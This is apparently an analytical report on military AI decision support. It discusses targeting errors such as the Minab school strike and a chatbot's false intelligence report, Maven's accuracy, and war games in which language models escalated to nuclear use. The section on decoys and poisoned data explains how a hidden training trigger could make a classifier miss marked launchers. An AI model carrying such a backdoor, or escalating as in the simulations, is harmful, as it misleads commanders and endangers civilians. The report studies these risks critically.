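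The War College's researchers still reported findings that went against their sponsor's interests, and those findings deserve more weight for that reason. The sponsoring office had promised a dramatic gain, but the researchers told it that the gain was moderate, that the picture of the enemy was disappointing and that the hierarchy had survived.

### Tasks and enemies for which the tenets hold

The evidence for the whole chain is strongest in air combat. Pilots mostly need to know the position, speed and identity of a small number of aircraft, which radars can usually detect against an empty sky. They already have weapons, authority and a shared aim, so they can use new information within seconds. Missile defence at sea has many of the same features, which is why the early network theorists took their best examples from these two kinds of fighting.

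On land, the tenets hold best for coordinating friendly units, especially when they are moving quickly over open country. There is good evidence that sharing information improves awareness in these conditions. It plausibly improves results too, but its effect is hard to separate from those of armour, training and air power. When the enemy is hiding in a town, the second tenet, that sharing improves awareness, usually fails because units can share only what somebody has found out. Faster sharing still helps when one patrol discovers something that another needs.

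None of the networks in these studies faced an enemy able and determined to break them. The opposing fighters had only voice radio, the Iraqi army left the American networks almost alone, and the insurgents in Mosul and Kandahar avoided the sensors instead of attacking the links. Planners therefore cannot judge from the favourable results how much of the advantage would survive against China's armed forces, which have studied how to attack such networks since the 1990s. A force could partly test this in peacetime by repeating the F-15 trials against an opponent with its own data link and permission to jam.

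## Are the data and the models reliable enough in war?

A network that survives jamming can still carry a false report. Decision support software makes bad recommendations for four main reasons: its records are out of date, the battlefield looks different from its training images, an enemy has planted false data, or it connects unrelated facts. Better image recognition would help mainly with unfamiliar surroundings. It would have done little to prevent the deadliest known case, which began with an outdated database entry.

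### An old record: the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound. The US military's main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, according to the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The article summarises a September Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's internal inquiry, for which Bloomberg talked to more than two dozen current and former officials.

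Commercial satellite images show that walls and new entrances separated the school from the compound by about 2017. Images from 2018 show bright paint, a football pitch and markings for children's games. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Staff reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody corrected the main database entry.

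The New York Times had reported earlier that targeting officials used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, which show the football pitch already there seven years before the strike. The officials' images may have been older or less detailed than reported, or nobody may have checked them for signs of a school.

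Planners can estimate how quickly such a list goes out of date. Suppose one listed military site in 200 passes to civilian use each year, and nobody rechecks the list for seven years. About 3.4 per cent of the entries would then be wrong (1 − 0.995⁷), or 34 in a list of 1,000. A classifier's score would not reveal these errors, because it is based only on what the image shows, however old the image is. A much simpler program could help by flagging every target whose latest image is more than a few months old.

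Some staff at US Central Command apparently thought Maven already did something like this. Officials told Bloomberg that these staff relied too heavily on the system and expected it to notice old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that others were responsible for data quality and for detecting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. After the strike, the company added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools said they had already found some anomalies, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

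Minab therefore does not clearly support either side of the argument about data. Critics can say that a system with more than 150 data inputs did not prevent the mistake. But advocates of data-centric warfare have complained since 2003 about this kind of separation, where one office has information that another needs. If the analyst's note had been attached to the target's record, a planner might have seen it. The new tools will have the same weakness as the old ones if they cannot read the system that stores the next such note.

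Officials said that the order for an overwhelming assault had also left less time to finalise targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. With Maven's help, staff did in minutes much of the work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. No member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site. But fixed sites can be checked long before a war. If each check took half an hour, 63 analysts could recheck 1,000 sites in one eight-hour shift.

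In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed people, not software. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. This explanation is compatible with the officials' complaint about Maven. People left the entry uncorrected and people approved the strike, but a system that quickly moves 1,000 entries from a database to a target list moves the incorrect entries just as quickly.

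The Free Press Journal puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* puts it at 175 to 180, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was indiscriminate and therefore a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN body that received the report.

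The Trump administration at first blamed Iran, until weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported in July that the results were still unpublished. Early findings that reached CNN traced the coordinates to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Lawmakers then asked whether a person had verified the target, according to Military Times. Admiral Cooper has said his forces used AI tools in the campaign, but the United States has not officially said whether AI contributed to this strike. Anonymous officials made the claims about over-reliance. NDTV noted in the autumn that public reporting had not established that AI selected the school.

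### Unfamiliar terrain and weather

A classifier learns whatever separates the labels in its training images, which may include the shadow a truck casts on sand or the contrast between a warm engine and cool ground. In the field, snow can hide a vehicle's edges, and trees can break up its outline. Engineers call such a mismatch between training and use *distribution shift*. The program still produces labels when this happens, and its confidence scores may stay high.

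The published figures for Maven's image recognition are rough, and they are now history:

| Software | Conditions | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First models, from 2017 | New terrain, uncertain conditions | Below 30 per cent, at times below 10 |
| Version in use by 2024 | Desert whose appearance changes with the weather | Can fall below 30 per cent |
| Version used in Ukraine from 2022 | Snow, dense foliage, decoys | Reduced, with no figure given |

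The figures for the first models come from Katrina Manson's book, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). Airwars reported the problems in deserts and Ukraine, and The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) attributes the 30 per cent figure to US officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Developers have since had years of new images and better methods, so the software of 2026 is probably much more accurate. It is hard to say how much more, because officials tend to describe newer versions by their speed. In 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield".

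It is also unclear what "accuracy" means in these reports. It could mean that fewer than 30 of every 100 boxes on the screen are right, so analysts waste time but can see the mistakes. Or it could mean that the software finds fewer than 30 of every 100 real vehicles, so analysts never see most of what they are looking for. Raising the confidence threshold for showing a box would reduce the first kind of error but tend to increase the second.

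A single overall accuracy figure would be little better. Suppose a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time in clear weather and 30 per cent of the time in snow. If a fifth of the test images show snow, its overall accuracy is 78 per cent. If nine in ten images from a winter campaign show snow, its accuracy there is only 36 per cent. A commander therefore needs figures for each kind of terrain and weather, and a warning when the drone's video no longer resembles anything in the tests.

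Even a perfect vehicle detector can contribute to a wrongful death. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and took off his right arm.

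The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was inside. A test of vehicle detection would have counted Barisha as a success, and as a case where the software outperformed people.

### Decoys and poisoned data

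An enemy, unlike snow, can study the classifier and try to fool it. The oldest method is to deceive the sensors with a decoy, such as an inflatable launcher with a heater where the engine would be. Decoys can undo much of what engineers gain in ordinary tests. Suppose a region has 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers, and a classifier flags 9 of the 10. If its developers cut false alarms to 0.1 per cent of the other vehicles, it wrongly flags about 10 of them, so nearly half of its flags (9 of 19) are correct. If the enemy then puts out 30 decoys and the classifier accepts 18 as launchers, only about a quarter of its flags (9 of 37) are correct, even though the software has not changed.

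*Data poisoning* corrupts the data that software learns from or looks up. An attacker who can add images to a training set might include launchers painted with a certain stripe and label them "fuel tanker". The trained classifier would pass every test on ordinary launchers but miss the striped ones. Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg demonstrated this kind of hidden trigger in 2017 with a program for reading American road signs, which mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. An attacker might instead alter the records the model consults, such as by changing a depot's entry to "school" or a school's entry to "depot".

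Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that armed forces are making such attacks more attractive. Decision support works better with more data, so its users combine military intelligence with commercial and public sources. Each added source also gives an enemy another place to insert false information. Military sensors and databases are fairly well protected, but anyone can post a forged document or a synthetic photograph online. The article adds that an attacker who only wants to fool a targeting system may cause civilian deaths.

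The evidence for this danger is uneven. Armies have used decoys in almost every modern war, and decoys hindered Maven in Ukraine. Poisoning is well supported by laboratory research, but outsiders would find a wartime case hard to recognise, since the attacker would want to keep using the method and the victim would not want to reveal the weakness. An attacker also has to reach the training data before the developers finish the model, and later retraining on clean data may remove the effect. False public information is easier to supply, and the attacker does not need to know which program will read it.

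### Facts that do not belong together

Software that combines sources can produce a false conclusion even when every source is true and no enemy has interfered. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the amount of data. For example, a program that compares 2,000 ships with 500 intercepted messages checks a million pairs. If an unrelated ship and message look connected only once in 100,000 comparisons, the program will find about ten false connections, or about forty if the numbers of ships and messages both double. An analyst who sees only one of them may think it too striking to be a coincidence.

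On 18 September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the closest known case from the war with Iran. In the spring, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme through the Middle East, and the military prepared to intercept it. Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were already in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

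An analyst at a special operations command had used the chatbot to examine information from the US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that decision-makers are used to treating documents in this format as reliable.

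This second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. A colleague reading the chatbot conversation would have recognized it as one, and might have asked how the program knew what was in the hold. The standard format hid the fact that the text came from a chatbot. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had already created a uniform notice for its own AI-generated products in 2025. A similar notice on the ship report, with links to the manifest and the intercepts, would have let any reader ask at the start what officials asked only when the aircraft were in the air.

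CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. Accounts differ on whether the analyst supplied the secret intelligence or the system retrieved it. The chatbot may have linked a true intercept to the wrong ship, misread an ordinary item on the manifest, or invented the connection. Only the first would be purely a failure of fusion, and each would need a different remedy. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN.

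The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* cites a source who said that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies since these tools became common. Officials also said that no single set of rules governs how analysts use AI or check its output. The claim about similar errors rests on one anonymous person, but it is plausible because offices are adopting different systems with different safeguards.

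### Somalia before and after Maven

Individual cases show how a recommendation can go wrong, but not whether AI makes targeting better or worse overall, because staffs working without AI also use old maps, misidentify vehicles and connect unrelated facts. The most direct attempt at a broader comparison is Shabibi's analysis of Somalia, which Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026. Maven reached the American base at Baledogle in December 2017. Airwars had been recording alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after.

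| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum estimate of civilian deaths more than tripled, and most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a rise in deaths per strike.

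The rise from one in seven strikes (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153) could be due to chance. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would still appear about a quarter of the time. Deaths per strike vary even more, because one strike on a crowded house can change the average. The counts are also disputed. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, citing a Guardian investigation, reports that US Africa Command accepts that it has killed 6 civilians in Somalia over the years, while Airwars puts the figure at up to 170.

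A bigger problem is that other things changed at nearly the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The new rules were looser than the old ones, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any software. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Somalia in President Obama's eight years and 219 in Trump's first four, which suggests how much depended on policy. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that a separate investigation by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism linked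 civilian casualties in four countries to the rules for authorising strikes.

The looser rules also took effect before the "before" period ended, so the two periods are not cleanly separated. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven. If the software contributed to 30 of the 153 strikes and doubled the expected deaths in each, the average for all 153 would rise by only about 20 per cent. If it halved those deaths, the average would fall by about 10 per cent. Either effect could be too small to distinguish from the effects of the changes in policy.

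Shabibi concedes much of this. Bot Mutiny quotes the article as calling it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample of cases. The analysis therefore cannot show that Maven killed more civilians, but it does count against the claim that AI made strikes in Somalia visibly safer. The looser rules could still have hidden a real improvement. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", a claim that also needs evidence about particular strikes.

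### The records that would settle it

The American strike that killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq shows how much depends on keeping records. It was one of more than 85 strikes on the night of 2 February 2024, and the missile hit a parked car near him. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, credited AI with helping to identify that night's targets. The command first told Airwars and The Independent that there was "no indication" of any use of AI, but later said it had no way of knowing whether this was one of the strikes Moore meant.

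The command also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of civilian harm. If so, the car may have been the intended target, and the failure may have been not knowing that a man was beside it. Or a person or software may have misidentified the car. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the command's answer implies it cannot trace the information that led to a strike. If she is right, nobody can use al-Rawi's death as evidence for or against the software's reliability.

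A useful record of each strike would include the software version, its labels and scores, the age of the newest image, the date when someone last verified the site, and the terrain and weather. It would also state what the staff changed and what a later assessment found at the target. The record should also include recommendations that the staff rejected, because without them nobody can work out how often the software is wrong. The Pentagon could publish a summary in the yearly report on civilian harm that it must send Congress. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the Pentagon accepts in the latest report that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians. The Pentagon could add a column showing whether AI contributed to each strike.

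Comparing strikes with and without AI would still be misleading if staffs used AI mostly for the hardest or the easiest targets. Exercises that compare similar staffs with and without the software avoid this, provided the test problems include old records, snow, decoys and planted documents. During a war, a force could run the software on past cases whose outcomes it knows and check which of the force's mistakes the software would have caught or repeated.

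It may be possible to collect enough cases. Suppose software halves the share of strikes that harm civilians, from 20 to 10 per cent. Researchers would need about 200 comparable strikes with the software and 200 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. The campaign against Iran hit more than 13,000 targets, according to NDTV, so it could supply enough cases if the records exist. In Somalia, there were about six strikes a month in the two years after Maven arrived. At that rate, 200 strikes would take almost three years. Under the Pentagon's rule that new models should reach users within 30 days, the software would have changed many times before anyone knew how well the first version had worked.

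## Does deciding faster help, and does it raise the risk of escalation?

Buyers of AI decision support most often expect it to save time. They tend to treat three claims as one: that AI shortens staff work, that shorter staff work leads to better decisions, and that better decisions change the outcome of a war. There is good evidence that AI shortens staff work. A few exercises suggest that it can also improve plans, but it is much harder to establish whether it changes the outcome of a war.

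### Planning experiments in Las Vegas

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three two-week experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Developers, mostly from private companies, wrote tools to help battle managers, who follow a fight on screens and direct aircraft.

The first experiment covered an early step, deciding which actions against an object are possible, permitted and desirable. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that American and Canadian crews worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. In the second experiment, crews matched weapons to targets. In the third, American, Canadian and British crews planned whole operations, such as moving aircraft whose base had been damaged or protecting a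 drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) gives the results of the third experiment.

| Experiment | People without AI | With AI | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April | Baseline | Decisions in a seventh of the time | Similar error rates |
| DASH-2, summer | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds | "On par" with people overall |
| DASH-3, September | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97 per cent for the best tool, 48 per cent for people |

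Flaws in the experiments can hardly explain such large time savings. The first experiment may overstate the gain somewhat, because the crews used the software second, after they had practised. Having half the crews start with the software would have removed this problem.

The evidence on quality is weaker. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that, after DASH-2, a Space Force general said some of the software's plans would not have worked and the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments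 With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). One algorithm's recommendations were valid only 70 per cent of the time before a possible correction, and at that rate about 90 of every 300 would be invalid.

DASH-3 produced the most impressive figures, but they compare the best of several tools with people in general. The published accounts omit the other tools' scores and the number of plans. The plans were judged viable or not by staff of the Air Force, which wants to develop such software. The scores would have been more convincing if the assessors had not known whether a person or a program had written each plan.

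Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, listed other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand and an hour to work. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The developers of the best tool had reorganised the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the tool could use. The organisers added weather by hand, so the experiment only partly tested the weakness that DASH-2 had exposed.

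Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. If all 13 took equally long, eliminating one would shorten the process by about 8 per cent.

DASH-3 therefore supports a limited claim that well-prepared software can beat tired, hurried people at producing workable plans for unfamiliar problems. Staffs in war are often tired and hurried. But the DASH-3 organisers had already defined the problems. The best model in *MA-Bench* met only 62 per cent of the requirements when it had to define a problem itself.

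Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports no times or success rates for the latest DASH experiment. Ohlund now wants people to weigh trade-offs in problems with no perfect answer, which he calls essential for "cognitive superiority". A viability score is less useful for such problems, because several plans may be viable and serve different aims.

### The 18th Airborne Corps

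The best-known claim about Maven's performance comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024) studied this work in *Building the Tech Coalition*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Her team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise.

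In Scarlet Dragon, soldiers practised finding possible targets, filtering out those they could not lawfully attack, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. They began with simulations and ended by firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco, too, reports that about 20 people matched the much larger targeting cell of 2003, which is a saving in labour rather than an improvement in performance. The evidence on speed is an officer's statement to C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, that getting a target through the process now took less than a minute.

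Probasco studied how the Army and its suppliers had built the system, so she did not test it. She gives no error rates and does not name anyone independent of the corps who scored the comparison. She says army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. A year later, Vice Admiral Whitworth said Maven could do that. The Army may have reached that rate in the meantime, but neither of them gave a test result.

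Her evidence is better on a slower cycle, that of improving the software. Every 90 days, the developers changed the software, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and both groups learned what had gone wrong. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. An organisation may gain more from correcting its tools every few months than from saving another minute on each target.

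### How to use the time saved

A staff that finishes its work early can strike sooner or keep watching. Suppose a classifier flags 100 trucks, of which 80 are launchers, and each truck stays for an hour on average and leaves at a random time. A staff that strikes after one minute hits about 79 launchers and 20 other trucks. A staff that watches each truck for 20 minutes can rule out three quarters of those that aren't launchers, but 28 per cent of the trucks leave in that time, so it hits about 57 launchers and 4 other trucks.

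Striking at once therefore destroys more than 20 extra launchers but also leads to 16 extra mistakes. The faster staff may be right if the launchers are about to fire at a city, but it is almost certainly wrong if the other vehicles are buses. Software that saves ten minutes helps in both cases, but only if commanders can use those minutes for observation when they need to. A headquarters that measures its performance by strikes per hour discourages them from doing so.

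### The tempo of the war with Iran

The war with Iran is the largest case so far for studying whether deciding faster affects a war's outcome. US Central Command counted about 1,000 targets struck on the first day, 28 February 2026, and more than 13,000 by April.

Admiral Cooper has credited AI tools with speeding up the work, but the first day's total does not prove that they made such a pace possible. In March 2003, American and British forces launched several hundred cruise missiles at Iraq in one day without Maven, though with much larger staffs. Many targets on an opening day are buildings and bases that analysts listed long before, as the outdated entry for the school in Minab shows. Maven could help staffs sort such lists, match each entry with a weapon and revise the plan as results came in. Its main contribution may have been letting fewer people prepare more strikes.

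Summers's figure of 86 seconds per decision adds little because it appears to be 24 hours divided by 1,000 targets. That gives the average time between strikes, not the time anyone took to decide. Many people work on different targets at once, and they may have started days earlier.

The count passed 13,000 no earlier than the start of April, so the remaining 12,000 strikes took at least about 31 days, an average of no more than roughly 390 a day. The software did not slow down after the first day, so something else probably limited the pace. The United States may have run short of listed targets, aircraft or suitable weapons, or its leaders may have decided to strike less.

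Weapon stocks can quickly become the limit on the pace of strikes. Suppose a force has 3,000 long-range missiles and receives 50 new ones a month. At 400 a day, it would use up its stock in about a week, and a month's production would last three hours. Faster targeting would make the missiles run out sooner. The force could then switch to cheaper bombs, but its aircraft would have to fly closer to the targets, so it would first need to destroy the enemy's air defences. The Pentagon keeps many details of its stocks secret, so the published counts are not enough to determine whether stocks or staff work set the limit in Iran.

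Speed can also save interceptors. If a truck-mounted launcher would have fired five more missiles and the defenders use two interceptors against each, destroying it in time saves ten. This is the strongest military argument for a short kill chain against Iran, because the benefit depends on reaching the launcher before it fires or leaves.

These counts don't measure what the strikes achieved politically. A government can lose thousands of buildings and vehicles and still reject its opponent's terms. A single mistake, such as the strike on the school in Minab, can have larger political effects than hundreds of successful strikes.

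To credit faster decisions with a political result, a researcher would need evidence that Iran's leaders made a concession because of the strikes, and that a slower campaign against the same targets would not have produced it. Earlier wars give reason to doubt that military speed brings political results. NATO expected to bomb Yugoslavia for a few days in 1999 and had to continue for 78. The quick capture of Baghdad in 2003 did not prevent the insurgency that followed.

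### Minutes instead of hours in Ukraine

According to many accounts of the war in Ukraine, the time between sighting a target and firing at it has shrunk from hours to minutes. American staff using Maven helped by passing on possible targets, but AI is only part of the explanation. Like McGiffin's tank crew, a crew flying a small explosive drone can find, identify and attack a vehicle without help from another unit, which removes most of the handoffs that cause delay.

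Short decision times have greatly affected the fighting. Vehicles that stop in view of a drone may survive only minutes, so both armies spread out, hide and move supplies at night or in small loads. But Russia, like Ukraine, has drones and fast targeting. Neither side has advanced rapidly across the main front since late 2022, which fits the network theorists' prediction that the advantage shrinks when both sides have similar systems.

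Supplies mattered at least as much, because getting a target in one minute instead of thirty doesn't help a gun crew that has no shells. In the winter of 2023–24, while the US Congress delayed military aid, Ukrainian gunners rationed their shells, and Russia captured the town of Avdiivka in February.

Ukraine has not achieved a breakthrough, but its smaller army has held most of its ground and might have lost more with slower targeting. Ukraine also had Western weapons, a mobilised population and good knowledge of the terrain, so it is unclear from the course of the war how much faster decisions contributed.

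### When two fast systems react to each other

In a crisis before a war, the enemy is watching for signs of attack and can mistake a quick precaution for one.

One country's software might detect launcher trucks leaving their garages and recommend putting bombers on alert. The other country's software might then detect activity at the bomber base and recommend dispersing more launchers. Each staff would be approving a sensible precaution, but the other side's sensors would report it as a new warning.

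Suppose the first warning was a mistake, and people need four hours to discover this. If each side takes six hours to react, the correction arrives before either has moved. If each takes six minutes, the two sides will have made 40 moves by then, perhaps before officials have arranged the first telephone call.

The effect of those 40 moves depends on how strongly each side responds. The strength of the moves grows about 45-fold if each is 10 per cent stronger than the one before it (1.1⁴⁰ ≈ 45), but falls to under 2 per cent of its starting level if each is 10 per cent weaker (0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015). Fast reactions are therefore most dangerous between sides that tend to respond with slightly more force than they received.

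On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs in US financial markets sold to one another so quickly that share prices collapsed within minutes. A safety mechanism at a Chicago exchange then halted trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Two hostile countries have no comparable authority that can halt both sides at once.

With decision support, the person who approves each move can provide the pause, but only if they stop to check the information. Officials did so at a late stage, when they rechecked the chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship. If the military had moved from report to boarding a few hours faster, the check might have come too late. That case involved one side's software, while the evidence about several AI systems reacting to one another comes from simulations.

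### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have used war games to test whether language models tend to escalate conflicts. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The same model controlled every country in a given simulation, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in a neutral situation, after an invasion and after a cyberattack.

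All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even in the neutral situation. The simulated countries tended to build up arms in response to one another, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The models are now several generations old, and the simulation had no human players to compare them with.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with human experts in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or only state the team's decision. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange between the players. People in a real headquarters might talk one another out of an idea, so a model that produces a decision without that argument may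 lack one source of restraint.

The strategy scholar Kenneth Payne ran the most detailed recent games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

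At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. In these games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After one side threatened or carried out a nuclear attack, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play most. Without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. In 12 games, a difference in wins that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time, but its levels of escalation also rose sharply. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects. The deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time to compute an answer. The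 games therefore show the effect of believing that time is short, a belief that a human leader might also pass on to an adviser.

Payne's simulation also included accidents, occasionally replacing a player's action with a more aggressive one. Only that player knew the change was unintended. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen an extreme but lesser action, which an accident then escalated. This resembles the danger of two fast systems, because the opponent had to react to what it saw and could not learn what had gone wrong.

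Payne's rules may exaggerate the models' willingness to escalate. Every game had a winner, even when it ended in nuclear war, but a real nuclear war might leave the winner with little to govern. Some scenarios told the player that an opportunity might never come again, and one of the two leaders had a reputation for taking risks. A model that plays such a role well is at least partly following its instructions.

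### A much lower rate in single decisions

Researchers at CSIS and Scale AI used a different method and found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times with the answers in random order, producing about 380,000 responses.

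Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was used in both this test and Payne's games, so the contrast does not come only from using different models.

Repetition accounts for part of the difference. An average game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns, which gives two players about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of resulting in nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47). For 95 per cent of games to include it, the chance would have to be about 9 per cent per choice. The rules, the role-playing and the build-up of hostility could explain the rest. A real crisis also involves many decisions, so a low rate of nuclear use in single answers could still add up to a considerable risk over the whole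 crisis.

Jensen and colleagues also found the advice inconsistent. All five answers to the same question about escalation agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who wants support for a forceful plan could exploit this, perhaps unintentionally, by repeating the question. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, someone who asks five times has about a two-in-three chance of getting that advice at least once (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

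The country a model advised affected its answers more than the wording did. Across the models, nuclear threats or use made up 31 per cent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies, so it isn't necessarily a flaw.

### From a simulated leader to a real adviser

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A model is more likely to write the assessment or list of options that a leader reads. Let *m* be the chance that the model recommends a nuclear threat, *h* the chance that the leader would make one without advice, and *w* the share of cases in which the leader follows the model. If the leader ignores the model in the other cases, the chance of a threat is (1 − *w*)*h* + *wm*. With *m* at 20 per cent and *h* at 5 per cent, a leader who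 follows the model half the time makes a threat in 12.5 per cent of cases.

War games between models give estimates of *m* under particular rules. They provide almost no evidence about *w*, although Rivera and colleagues warned that leaders might come to rely on such advice with little thought. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers from which to estimate *h*. If an angry or frightened leader would have made the threat anyway, a cautious model could lower the risk. The formula also omits the model's influence on which options the leader considers.

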